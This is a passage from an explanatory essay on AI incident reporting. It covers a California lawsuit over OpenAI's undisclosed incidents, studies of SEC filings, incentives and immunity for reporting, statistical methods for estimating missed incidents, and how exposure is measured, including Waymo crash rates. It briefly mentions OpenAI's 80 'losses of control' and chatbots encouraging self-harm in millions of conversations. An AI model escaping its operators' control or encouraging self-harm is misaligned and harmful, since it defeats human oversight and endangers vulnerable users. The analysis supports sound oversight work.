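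But silence wouldn't have protected OpenAI either. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems and could have announced it whatever OpenAI did. Bonta also objects to what OpenAI withheld, alleging in the complaint that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, which would be harder to allege if the company had described its failures promptly.

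How strongly the suit discourages silence depends partly on how a court counts violations. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each undisclosed incident counted as one violation, the total would be about $270,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be $5 billion if the court instead counted one violation per misled user and there were a million such users.

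The case is undecided, but its effect on companies' candour should eventually be visible in who reveals incidents first. If companies' own disclosures fell sharply in 2027, for example, the cause could be better safeguards or more caution about disclosing. Caution would be the more likely explanation if victims and independent researchers kept finding as many incidents as before, because their discoveries don't depend on companies' willingness to talk.

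### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about *material* risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Two studies by different researchers, both published in autumn 2026, compared these filings with the public record of AI incidents. The later study cites the earlier one.

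In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 1,389 entries dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and could match 307 to a US-listed company. They then looked for each incident in that company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the following 12 months. They could identify only 4 of the 307 incidents. For 3 more, the company mentioned a legal consequence such as a lawsuit without properly describing the event. In 278 cases it offered only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and in 22 the researchers found nothing related.

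The general language often had little to do with what had happened, and it matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The few incidents that companies disclosed had mostly affected their accounts or led to formal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported $478 million for its robotaxi business, Cruise.

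Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, asked the more lenient question of whether the company had ever warned investors about that *kind* of harm. They combined three incident databases and found 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had made filings both before and after. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples. In 950 cases, half the total, the company did not mention the type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases.

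| | Chincholikar and Chawla | Allmendinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of incidents | AI Incident Database | AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and OECD monitor |
| Incidents matched | 307, at 21 companies | 1,901, from a pool of 328 companies |
| What they looked for | The incident, in the next 12 months of filings | The type of risk, before and after the incident |
| Incident reported by the company | 4 (1.3%) | 33 (1.7%) |
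| No mention even of the type of risk | Not measured in the same way | 950 (50%) |

The two low percentages agree but don't independently confirm each other, because both studies use the AI Incident Database and a few large technology companies dominate both samples. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the 307 incidents. Both samples also leave out private companies, including OpenAI, which Allmendinger and colleagues link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

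Each study has weaknesses. Chincholikar and Chawla did not search press releases, earnings calls or company blogs, where a company could have disclosed an incident. To check their keyword searches, they read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found nothing they had missed, but with a sample that small, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7%. In the larger study, the share of incidents without a matching warning depends on how finely the risks are divided. It falls from 50% with 24 types of risk to 42% with 7 broader types.

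Neither study shows that companies broke the law. A misleading AI-generated picture in Google's search results may matter a lot to the person in it but hardly at all to Alphabet's shareholders. Companies probably leave most incidents undisclosed because they have no duty to disclose them.

The pattern of disclosure fits the idea that companies report harms once they become expensive to the company. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Crash victims can sue, but no particular person has a claim when the public is misinformed. The researchers studied filings, not costs, so they can't confirm that this is the reason.

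The share of incidents without any matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. A single general sentence is often enough to count as a match, so the fall may not reflect greater candour. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, and that many of the statements were generic. Investors still read very little about what AI has already done, even though companies now write far more about what it might do.

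### Looking harder and looking worse

Better monitoring can make a company look worse on actual incidents as well as on near misses. Suppose two companies each run 100 million agent tasks a year. Company A has 100 incidents and detects 80% of them. Company B has 200 and detects 10%. If both report everything they find, A reports 80 and B reports 20. A league table would show A with four times B's incident rate, although its actual rate is half of B's.

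Hospitals have had this problem with blood clots, a common surgical complication that doctors often find only by scanning. In 2013 Karl Bilimoria and colleagues compared nearly 2,800 American hospitals. The quarter that scanned least found about 5 clots per 1,000 patients, and the quarter that scanned most found about 13.5. Patients choosing a hospital by its clot rate would have tended to avoid those that scanned most.

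The same applies to OpenAI's 80 losses of control. A competitor that admits to none may have better containment or worse monitoring, or no prosecutor may have asked. Ranking companies by reported incidents also gives them a reason to monitor less closely. A fairer table would show how well each company's monitoring works. For instance, an outside tester could plant known failures and publish the share each company caught.

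Careful companies stand to gain from good official statistics. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without them, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

### Payment and penalties

Paying for reports can work, as the fee for Victorian doctors suggests. Hospital staff in northern Sweden reported over 50% more adverse drug reactions after researchers began giving them lottery tickets for each report. But a payment large enough to matter to an AI company would reward it for having incidents. Small payments make more sense for outsiders who find a fault, and software companies already pay outsiders who find security flaws.

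Employers sometimes give workers a financial reason not to report incidents. A factory that pays its workers a bonus for every month without an accident also discourages them from reporting a sprained wrist. An AI company that tied managers' bonuses to a low incident count would have the same problem.

Penalties make failing to report an incident more expensive, but only in proportion to the chance of discovery. A €15 million fine with a 2% chance of discovery costs a company €300,000 on average, which may be less than one lawsuit. Raising that chance to 20% has the same effect as making the fine ten times larger, and it also yields better data. Inspections, whistleblower protection and requirements that companies keep their test logs all raise the chance of discovery.

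There is some evidence that compulsory disclosure improves safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But government inspectors had produced much of that record, so the operators had little opportunity to leave things out, and no inspector keeps a comparable record on AI companies.

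In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose adding AI risks to existing securities filings. They cite a 2023 rule that gives companies four days to report a material cyberattack. A similar rule for AI would reveal costly incidents sooner, but if it covered only material incidents, harms that don't concern investors would still go unreported.

### Confidentiality and limited immunity

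Another approach is to make reporting less risky for companies. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs a site where companies can confidentially report attacks such as tampering with their models, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The company is usually the victim of such attacks, so it has less to fear from reporting them. That is one reason McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents. A database built this way would contain little about harm that companies do to other people.

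NASA's voluntary scheme for aviation staff, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, goes further by protecting people who report their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, handed the scheme to NASA a year after setting it up. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* similarly recommends that AI companies report to an independent body, though it would make some reports compulsory.

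A pilot who breaks a rule, say by flying at the wrong altitude, has ten days to send NASA a report and gets back a dated slip as proof. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it waives the fine or suspension. The waiver applies only if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly
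- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and has recently received more than 8,000 a month. This increase does not reflect a twentyfold rise in the danger of flying. The waiver probably accounts for some of the increase, but there are also more flights, and pilots can now file electronically.

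In 2001 Denmark passed a law that required air traffic controllers to report their errors, promised them confidentiality and protected them from punishment in most cases. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase shows how few errors controllers had been reporting when doing so could get them into trouble. Because the law changed several things at once, we can't tell from these figures how much the protection from punishment contributed.

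Copying the aviation system would not solve the problem McGregor describes, because that system protects individual pilots from a regulator, while AI companies mainly fear lawsuits from victims and state prosecutors. Even if the EU's AI Office promised not to fine a company for a breach it had reported, California could still sue. An AI version would work best for individual engineers who want to report a fault without losing their jobs.

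Protecting the companies would require a law that keeps reports out of court. The US has had one for hospitals since 2005. A patient who sues generally cannot obtain the error analysis that the hospital sent to an approved safety organisation, but can still obtain the medical records and question the staff.

### The case against protection

Critics of immunity object that it can shield negligence. A company could release a system it knew to be unsafe, then rely on prompt reports of each failure for protection. The aviation rules partly address this by excluding deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. The hospital law also limits the protection, because it covers only the report and leaves the underlying facts available to anyone who can find them by other means.

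That second answer is weaker for AI. An injured patient knows that something went wrong and can ask for the records. A wrongly rejected job applicant has no sign of the error, so the confidential report could be the only account of it. A law could deal with this by making protection conditional on telling the people harmed.

Confidentiality can also hide patterns from the public. If ten hospitals separately report the same fault in a diagnostic tool in confidence, patients may go on trusting it. NASA addresses this by publishing reports without names in a searchable database and issuing alerts about hazards. Removing names hides the identity of pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but it would rarely disguise one of the few leading AI companies. The authority would have to publish some reports late or in groups, and to name the product when warning users that it was still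 dangerous.

GovAI's proposal to test legal protection in trials, instead of granting it permanently, therefore seems sensible. The trials could adapt the aviation system's five-year condition so that a company that reports a failure keeps its protection the first time, but loses it if the same failure recurs because the company did not fix the cause.

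## Estimating how many incidents were missed

A company's silence is only one reason a harm may never reach the public record. Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database:

- *Detection*: someone notices the harm.
- *Attribution*: someone recognises that an AI system contributed to it.
- *Recording*: someone writes it down, and the record survives.
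- *Disclosure*: the record reaches a person who reports it, such as a journalist.
- *Capture*: a database's contributors or software find the report.
- *Scope*: the report fits the database's case definition.

The losses multiply because an incident must pass all six filters. If 70% of incidents pass each one, only about 12% (0.7⁶) pass them all. Even if a database's contributors found every published report, the share would rise only to 17%, and in practice they find far fewer. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named people. Most contributors happened to come across an article and sent it in.

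Averages also hide how much the chance of being recorded varies between harms. Suppose half of all harms have a 95% chance of passing each filter and the other half have a 45% chance. About 74% of the first kind would enter the database, but less than 1% of the second. About 99% of the entries would concern the first kind, and a reader might conclude that the second kind is rare.

CDC's *Lesson 5*, a training text on disease surveillance, shows where such losses occur, using figures from a 1977 study of shigellosis, a bacterial gut infection. Of every 100 people infected, 76 had symptoms, 28 saw a doctor, 9 had a sample cultured, 7 tested positive, and 6 were reported to the local health department. The department therefore learned of 86% of diagnosed cases but only 6% of infections. Stricter enforcement of the duty to report could have added at most one case per 100 infections, because nearly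 all the others had never been diagnosed. Reporting duties for AI companies have the same limit. They mainly affect whether companies disclose harms they know about, and can't reveal harms that nobody noticed or connected with AI.

### Which harms get through

The harms most likely to be recorded, such as fatal robotaxi crashes, are sudden, dramatic and obviously linked to AI, and they happen to English speakers who can make themselves heard. Discrimination by an algorithm has a moderate chance of being recorded, since it may come out in a lawsuit. Mengesha and colleagues give an example of a harm that would be missed, in which a credit-scoring model penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone describing the problem.

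Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. A third (447) involved sexualised depictions of children or their sexual exploitation. Only 79 involved addiction or compulsive use, and none involved desensitisation.

These proportions partly reflect how visible each harm is. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates and shared them in messaging groups. That left pictures and identifiable victims, and a prosecutor was soon involved. A teenager's dependence on a companion chatbot builds up over months, mostly in private, and may never produce an event that anyone could report. In a 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 52% of American teenagers said they regularly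 used AI companions, and 12% used them for emotional support. Using a companion isn't a harm in itself, but with so many users, we can't estimate how common dependence is from 79 reports of compulsive use, which also cover other kinds of AI.

Some categories in the study may be empty simply because the coders preferred a similar label. Each incident received only one code for harm to an individual, and the codebook contained both "emotional distress", with 36 incidents, and "anxiety / distress", with none. The study also has no first-hand accounts from children, because every report came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or other third party.

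### Comparing the record with a fuller source

The most direct way to estimate how complete a record is is to find another source that should contain nearly all the cases, then check what share of them the record includes. If a hospital treated 200 people for a disease and the health department heard about 80 of them, the department's record is 40% complete.

*Completeness of notifiable infectious disease reporting in the United States* (Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose, 2002) reviewed 33 studies that measured how completely cases were reported. Completeness ranged from 9% to 99% and depended more on the disease than on any other factor. It averaged 79% for AIDS, tuberculosis and sexually transmitted diseases as a group, and 49% for all other diseases. Many health departments run programmes that actively look for cases of the diseases in the first group.

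Multiplying a whole record by one factor gives a poor estimate because the right factor varies so widely between kinds of incident. CDC cites suggested factors of 2 for germs that typically cause severe gut illness and 38 for those that cause diarrhoea without bleeding. Suppose a health department has 50 reports of the severe kind and 10 of the mild kind. The estimated total is (50 × 2) + (10 × 38) = 480 cases. Nearly four-fifths of these cases are mild, even though five-sixths of the reports were severe. An AI incident database would need a separate factor for each kind of harm, and nobody has one for most kinds.

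The more complete source can also be wrong. *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011) compared diagnosis codes from eight large hospital systems with the state's notifications. In the later period, notifications were less than 50% complete for 49 of 53 diseases. But the hospital data included nine patients coded as having smallpox, a disease eradicated decades ago.

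Tuberculosis shows how much such errors matter. The hospitals had coded 1,439 patients as having it, and the state had reports for 100 of them, which suggests that reporting was 7% complete. A separate check of medical records found that only 29% of the tuberculosis codes were right. That leaves about 417 real cases, and completeness rises to 24% if all 100 reports were genuine. The true figure may be higher, because the study excluded patients whose cases were reported before the hospital diagnosed them.

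Sickbert-Bennett and colleagues also found that doctors and laboratories reported a larger share of cases when a disease had a simple, laboratory-based definition. The state received reports of 44% of salmonella cases but only 3% of cases of toxic shock syndrome, which a doctor has to recognise from a combination of symptoms. Most AI harms are closer to toxic shock syndrome, because someone has to recognise them from several signs rather than a single test.

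Few AI harms have a more complete record against which to check an incident database. Robotaxi crashes do, because operators must report them to NHTSA. For chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues had to construct an estimate. OpenAI had published the share of its weekly users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning, about 0.15%, and figures on how often its models responded badly in difficult test conversations. Mengesha and colleagues applied both to all American chatbot users and estimated that in about 4 million conversations in 2025, a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database has 12 matching entries, about one for every 330,000 of these conversations.

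That ratio is very rough. It assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, and Mengesha and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of two in either direction. It also compares unlike things, since only six of the 12 entries are individual cases. Even so, no plausible correction would make the database nearly complete for this harm. Most of these conversations probably didn't get past the first filter, because they ended without any injury that a relative or reporter would hear about.

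### Comparing two incomplete lists

Sometimes there is no fuller source, but there are two partial ones. Suppose database A has 120 incidents from one year, database B has 90, and 30 incidents are in both. B therefore includes a quarter of A's incidents. If B also includes a quarter of all the incidents that happened, its 90 entries imply a total of 360.

Biologists use this method to count fish. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The formula is known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

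**N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (120 × 90) / 30 = 360**

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists, m is the number of entries they share, and N is the estimated total. The formula tends to give too high an answer when m is small, and gives none at all when m is zero. Chapman's version corrects for this:

**N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (121 × 91) / 31 − 1 ≈ 354**

The two databases together contain 120 + 90 − 30 = 180 different incidents, so about 174 appear in neither. Chance alone could easily have made the overlap a little larger or smaller, which gives a 95% range of roughly 270 to 440. That range takes for granted that the method's assumptions hold:

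- Both lists cover the same kind of event, in the same place and period.
- Every entry is a genuine case.
- The analyst matches entries correctly.
- Being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other.
- Every incident has the same chance of getting onto a given list.

*Completeness of Neisseria meningitidis reporting in New York City, 1989–2010* (Arakaki, Ngai and Weiss, 2016) used two lists to estimate how many cases of meningococcal disease, a dangerous bacterial infection, the city's health department had missed. The department had 1,300 cases and hospital billing records had 1,525, with 631 in both. The formula gives a total of 3,142 cases, so the department had recorded 41% of them.

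They then examined the charts of 45 hospital patients from 2008 to 2010 whom the department had no record of. None of the charts contained laboratory evidence of the disease, and in 16 no doctor had even considered it. The answer changed a good deal depending on which cases they accepted:

| Assumption | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Every record on both lists is a genuine case | 41% |
| A third of the hospital-only records are coding errors | 51% |
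| No case is missing from both lists | 59% |
| Only confirmed and probable cases count (2008–2010) | 94% |

The department had recorded nearly all the confirmed and probable cases but missed many of the suspected ones. Both findings are useful, but quoting either 41% or 94% without the case definition would mislead people. AI databases record allegations, so they are closer to the top row of the table than to the bottom.

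Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on many of the same news sources. Suppose 1,000 incidents happened and newspapers covered 200 of them. Database A includes 120 of those 200 (60%), and database B includes 90 (45%). If the two choose independently among the covered incidents, they will share about 200 × 0.6 × 0.45 = 54. The formula then gives (120 × 90) / 54 = 200, which leaves out the 800 incidents that newspapers didn't cover.

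The formula estimates how many incidents the newspapers covered, rather than how many happened. The 800 that no newspaper covered could not appear on either list, so they cannot affect the result. Two lists drawn independently from all 1,000 incidents would have shared only about 11 entries. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the MIT tracker, which is built on it, would be an extreme case. Every entry in the tracker would match, and the formula would estimate that no incidents were missed.

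Unequal visibility causes the same problem even when the sources are separate. Suppose AI systems cause 100 conspicuous harms and 900 private ones, and each of two lists independently includes 60% of the conspicuous harms and 2% of the private ones. Each list has 78 entries and they share about 36, which gives an estimated total of about 167 instead of 1,000. Arakaki and colleagues dealt with this by estimating completeness separately for different groups of patients, and found 59% for those with meningitis, the most recognisable form of the disease, and 24% for the others. In the AI example, separate estimates would be right for the conspicuous harms but would hardly help with the private ones, because each list would include only 18 of them and the two lists would probably have none in common.

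Other errors make the estimate too high. If the analyst overlooks 10 of the 30 shared incidents because the two databases describe them differently, the Lincoln–Petersen total rises from 360 to 540. The total also rises if only one database accepts near misses, since these can't match anything in the other, or if one database's editors search for cases the other has missed. An analyst would have to remove hazards, duplicates and general stories from both the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database before comparing them.

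A better pair would be a news-based list and one drawn from another source, such as complaints to a consumer agency or claims to an insurer. A third list helps because it lets the analyst test whether two lists overlap more than they would if they were independent. Even with three lists, the estimate leaves out harms that none of them could have recorded.

Anyone who merges incident databases should publish how many incidents the databases had in common. Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates and credited each of their 1,331 incidents to a single source, so readers can't tell from the totals how much the three databases overlap.

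### Looking for an excess elsewhere

A hidden harm may still be recorded under a different name. John Graunt used this to estimate that London's bills of mortality hid 11,000 plague deaths in 1625. The bills listed 35,417 deaths from plague that year and 18,848 from everything else. Graunt wrote that London normally had between 7,000 and 8,000 burials a year in the surrounding years. He attributed the excess to plague, which brought the plague total to roughly 46,000.

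Graunt checked his estimate in two ways. In 1603, plague accounted for about four-fifths of all burials, and adding the 11,000 deaths to the plague count for 1625 brought that year's share to about the same level. In the milder plague of 1636, he moved 2,600 deaths, a quarter of the recorded plague figure, from other causes to plague. That left 10,359 deaths from other causes, in line with the years before and after.

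The weak point is the baseline of 7,000 to 8,000 ordinary burials. London County Council's later table of yearly burials lists 11,112 for 1623 and 12,210 for 1624, and Graunt mentions similar figures two pages after his calculation. He regarded both as sickly years. If 1625 would have been as bad as 1624 even without the plague, the excess falls from about 11,000 to about 6,600. But Graunt also believed that two-fifths of Londoners fled during the great plagues, which would have left fewer people in the city to die of ordinary causes and made the true excess larger. Other fevers, or hunger and neglect in houses that the authorities had shut up, may also have caused some of the extra deaths.

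Despite these doubts, the bills clearly attributed thousands of plague deaths to other causes. Deaths listed under those causes were more than 50% above those of the worst recent year, so even a rough baseline revealed the excess. The method works only when an effect is large compared with the usual variation, and most AI harms are far too small for that.

Suppose a country has about 50,000 suicides a year, and the figure usually varies by about 1,000. If chatbots contributed to 200 deaths, nobody could tell from the total. Extra deaths are easier to detect in a narrower group. Among teenagers, there might be 500 suicides a year with a usual variation of 30, so 100 extra deaths would stand out. Investigators would still have to examine individual cases to determine whether the cause was chatbots, social media or something else.

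Mengesha and colleagues tried to count AI-assisted breaches at large financial firms using a yearly analysis of data breaches by Verizon, an American telecoms company. Confirmed breaches in the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300 in a year. Among firms known to be large, they fell from 117 to 50, probably because different organisations had contributed data. No source recorded which breaches involved AI, and attackers mostly used it to speed up familiar methods, so the extra breaches could have had many causes. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that they could not classify the trend.

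| Harm | Where it might leave a trace | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud with cloned voices | Fraud complaints, bank refunds, surveys of victims | Victims may not know the voice was fake |
| Sexual deepfakes | Surveys, platforms' removal figures | People can't report pictures they haven't seen |
| Errors by hospital software | Death and injury rates before and after a hospital adopts it | Hospitals change other things at the same time |
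| Self-harm after talking to a chatbot | Coroners' files, chatbot companies' own data | Many other causes |
| Unfair rejection by screening or credit software | Decisions compared across groups of applicants | The company holds the data |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Surveys that follow the same users over time | No clear point at which harm begins |

Surveys are the most promising source for harms that victims recognise but rarely report. Suppose 20 of 2,000 randomly chosen adults say that someone has made a sexual deepfake of them. That is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. In a country with 50 million adults, this would imply roughly 300,000 to 750,000 victims, regardless of how many went to the police or a newspaper.

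A few mistaken answers can distort a survey of rare harms. If 20 of 2,000 respondents answer yes, and one respondent in 200 does so wrongly because they misunderstood the question, half of the positive answers are false. It helps to ask what happened and when, and to follow up on every yes. Official forms could also include questions that fraud victims can answer, such as whether the caller sounded like a relative who turned out not to have phoned, since victims can't be expected to know whether a voice was synthetic. Police forces that recorded this could track the number of such cases over time.

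### What to publish

Compilers should always be able to publish a *lower bound*, the number of different incidents on record, which is 180 in the two-list example. They first have to remove duplicates and false allegations. If a tenth of the entries turned out to be wrong, the bound would drop to 162. Mengesha and colleagues think even a database with some overcounting gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because so much goes unreported. But a regulator can learn almost nothing about the size of the problem from a bound of 12 entries against an estimated 4 million conversations.

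A range is more useful if readers can see what it depends on. For the two databases, a suitable note might be: "We know of 180 incidents. If the two lists were compiled independently, the total was probably between 270 and 440. Both rely on newspapers, so it may have been much higher." The last sentence matters most, because printing the range alone would present 440 as the upper limit when it accounts only for chance variation in the overlap. Graunt's calculation could carry a similar note, giving 6,600 hidden deaths if the right comparison was 1624 and 11,000 if the right comparison was an ordinary year.

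Where nobody has usable data, Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, they recommend publishing no estimate. A regulator may find that frustrating, but an invented figure is worse because others will repeat it without the caveats. The compiler should also say what information is missing. For teenagers' dependence on companion chatbots, a good start would be surveying the same teenagers every six months and obtaining the companies' figures on how long each of them spent talking to the chatbot.

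## Turning counts into rates

Even a complete count of harms has to be divided by exposure to show how dangerous a system is. The choice of what to count as exposure can change the resulting rate more than a large error in the count of harms would.

### Three denominators for one hospital

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, suggests three ways to measure exposure to AI in health care:

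- each output of a model, such as a risk score, whether or not a clinician sees it
- each decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation
- each patient encounter in which an AI system is active at all

Imagine two hospitals. In one year, 40 patients at hospital A and 30 at hospital B come to harm in care that involved AI.

| Denominator | Exposure at A | Harms per 100,000 at A | Exposure at B | Harms per 100,000 at B |
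|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 2,000,000 | 2 | 400,000 | 7.5 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 50,000 | 80 | 25,000 | 120 |
| Patient encounters | 20,000 | 200 | 20,000 | 150 |

The same 40 harms at hospital A give a rate of 2, 80 or 200 per 100,000, depending on the denominator. Hospital B is safer per patient, but A is safer per output and per decision. Outputs are the easiest of the three denominators to manipulate, because a software company could halve its harm rate per output by adding enough trivial alerts to double its product's outputs.

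Patient encounters are the easiest to estimate from existing data, but counting them gives the same weight to a case in which AI sorted the paperwork as to one in which it suggested the diagnosis. Santoro points out that hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if their electronic records flagged them, which most don't. Outputs are harder to use because a single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of them, and current records can't link a particular output to what later happened to the patient. Counting decisions seems best for a hospital that wants to know whether its software is safe to rely on, but it will have to count encounters until its records flag those decisions.

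None of these rates shows that AI caused the harm. Suppose doctors at hospital A use the software more often for difficult decisions, which make up half of the AI-assisted decisions but only a tenth of the unassisted ones. With AI, harm follows 40 of every 100,000 routine decisions and 120 of every 100,000 difficult ones. Without AI, the figures are 50 and 150. The overall rate is 80 with AI and 60 without it, so the software looks a third more dangerous, even though the harm rate is a fifth lower with AI for both routine and difficult decisions. As Santoro says, finding the cause requires a controlled comparison with unassisted care.

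A single rate can also hide a group that fares much worse. If 90% of patients have a rate of 60 per 100,000 and the other 10% have a rate of 260, the overall rate is 80. Santoro therefore wants hospitals to split the denominator by race, gender, insurance status and type of treatment. Hospitals have to record these details at the time, because nobody can reliably add them later.

### When nobody knows the denominator

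To calculate a rate of harm from hiring software, an analyst needs the number of applicants whose chances the software affected. Employers don't have to disclose this number, and the companies that sell the software don't report it. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of the 500 largest US companies use software to track job applicants, and that more than 90% of employers with such systems use them to make the first cut, but these percentages don't show how many applicants were affected.

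Dividing by the number of companies instead would be misleading. One employer may screen 500 applicants a year and another 500,000, yet each would count once. Nearly all large companies already have the software, so the number that have it can hardly grow. If they began using it for twice as many vacancies and complaints of discrimination doubled, the rate per company would double too, even though the risk to each applicant had stayed the same.

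Fraud has a similar problem. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate a trend for scams using cloned voices only by measuring exposure as the whole population at risk, which barely changes from year to year, so the rate follows nearly the same trend as the count. A better denominator would be the number of people fraudsters called, but fraudsters don't disclose that number, and few people report a call that didn't fool them. For deepfake scams, Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify the trend.

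### Crashes per mile

Santoro calls automated vehicles the one kind of AI for which the denominator problem largely doesn't exist. Crashes are easy to recognise, US companies must report them, and distance is an obvious measure of exposure. But this slightly overstates the case, because no national rule requires companies to report their miles. Waymo, a robotaxi company, publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, while its competitors publish little or nothing.

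The newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and divides crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In an earlier comparison covering 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% below that of human drivers, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below.

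The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, has since made its own comparison and submitted it to a journal. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 crash reports that companies had sent to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2024:

- Merging duplicates left 977 incidents.
- Some incidents had happened off public roads or with a person driving, some weren't really crashes, and two had no usable description. Removing these left 736.
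- A reasonable person would have reported, or might have reported, 159 of the 736 to the police.
- Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel accounted for 64 of the 159.

The Waymo cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had a rate of 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%.

**Crash severity.** The companies had to report many more trivial events than human drivers do, such as a car scraping its underside. Before the researchers removed minor events, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles. Comparing that rate with the human rate of 4.06 would have made the cars look nearly twice as dangerous as people, instead of about a third as dangerous.

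The result therefore depends heavily on the researchers' judgment of what a reasonable person would report. All three researchers coded the descriptions, and at least two had to agree. They also counted every "maybe" as reportable, which made Waymo's reduction look smaller. With only the 25 definite cases, it would have been 88%. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the crashes they had coded as reportable and 16% of those coded as not reportable.

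Analysts can instead compare only crashes in which an air bag opened or someone was hurt, which takes less judgement but leaves fewer crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's injury rate was 81% lower, based on 14 crashes. Another seven crashes were of unknown severity, but if all of them had caused injuries, the reduction would still have been about 72%.

**Road type.** Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the study, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeways from both the human crashes and the human miles. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would have made human drivers look safer than they are on the roads Waymo used. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) has since provided separate human crash rates for freeways, so researchers can assess driverless cars there too.

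City streets also differ from one another. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues used the average for each whole urban area, while Waymo adjusts its human figures to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In San Francisco, the human rate is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's figures. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains some of the gap, and the choice of streets probably explains much of the rest.

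Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90% below Waymo's own figure for human drivers but only about half the IIHS figure. The second comparison is rough because the periods and definitions don't match exactly. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, since cars operating in dense traffic shouldn't be compared with drivers in quiet suburbs. But anyone quoting the 90% should know that the adjustment makes a large difference to it.

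**Unreported human crashes.** About 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. One reason is that drivers want to avoid higher insurance premiums, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies are more likely to report every crash, because hiding one could put them out of business.

Waymo corrects for the missing reports by dividing the human rate of injury crashes by 0.68. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, compared with a corrected human rate of 3.77. The uncorrected human rate would be about 2.56, so the correction raises the estimated reduction from 74% to 82%. The estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported is national, and drivers in some cities may report more or fewer of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues instead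 removed the driverless crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported.

The comparison still has limits. Thirty-one of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty when they crashed, so fewer people could be hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't mean a robotaxi drives as well as a careful person. In Austin the two rates were about equal, but Waymo's was based on only two crashes.

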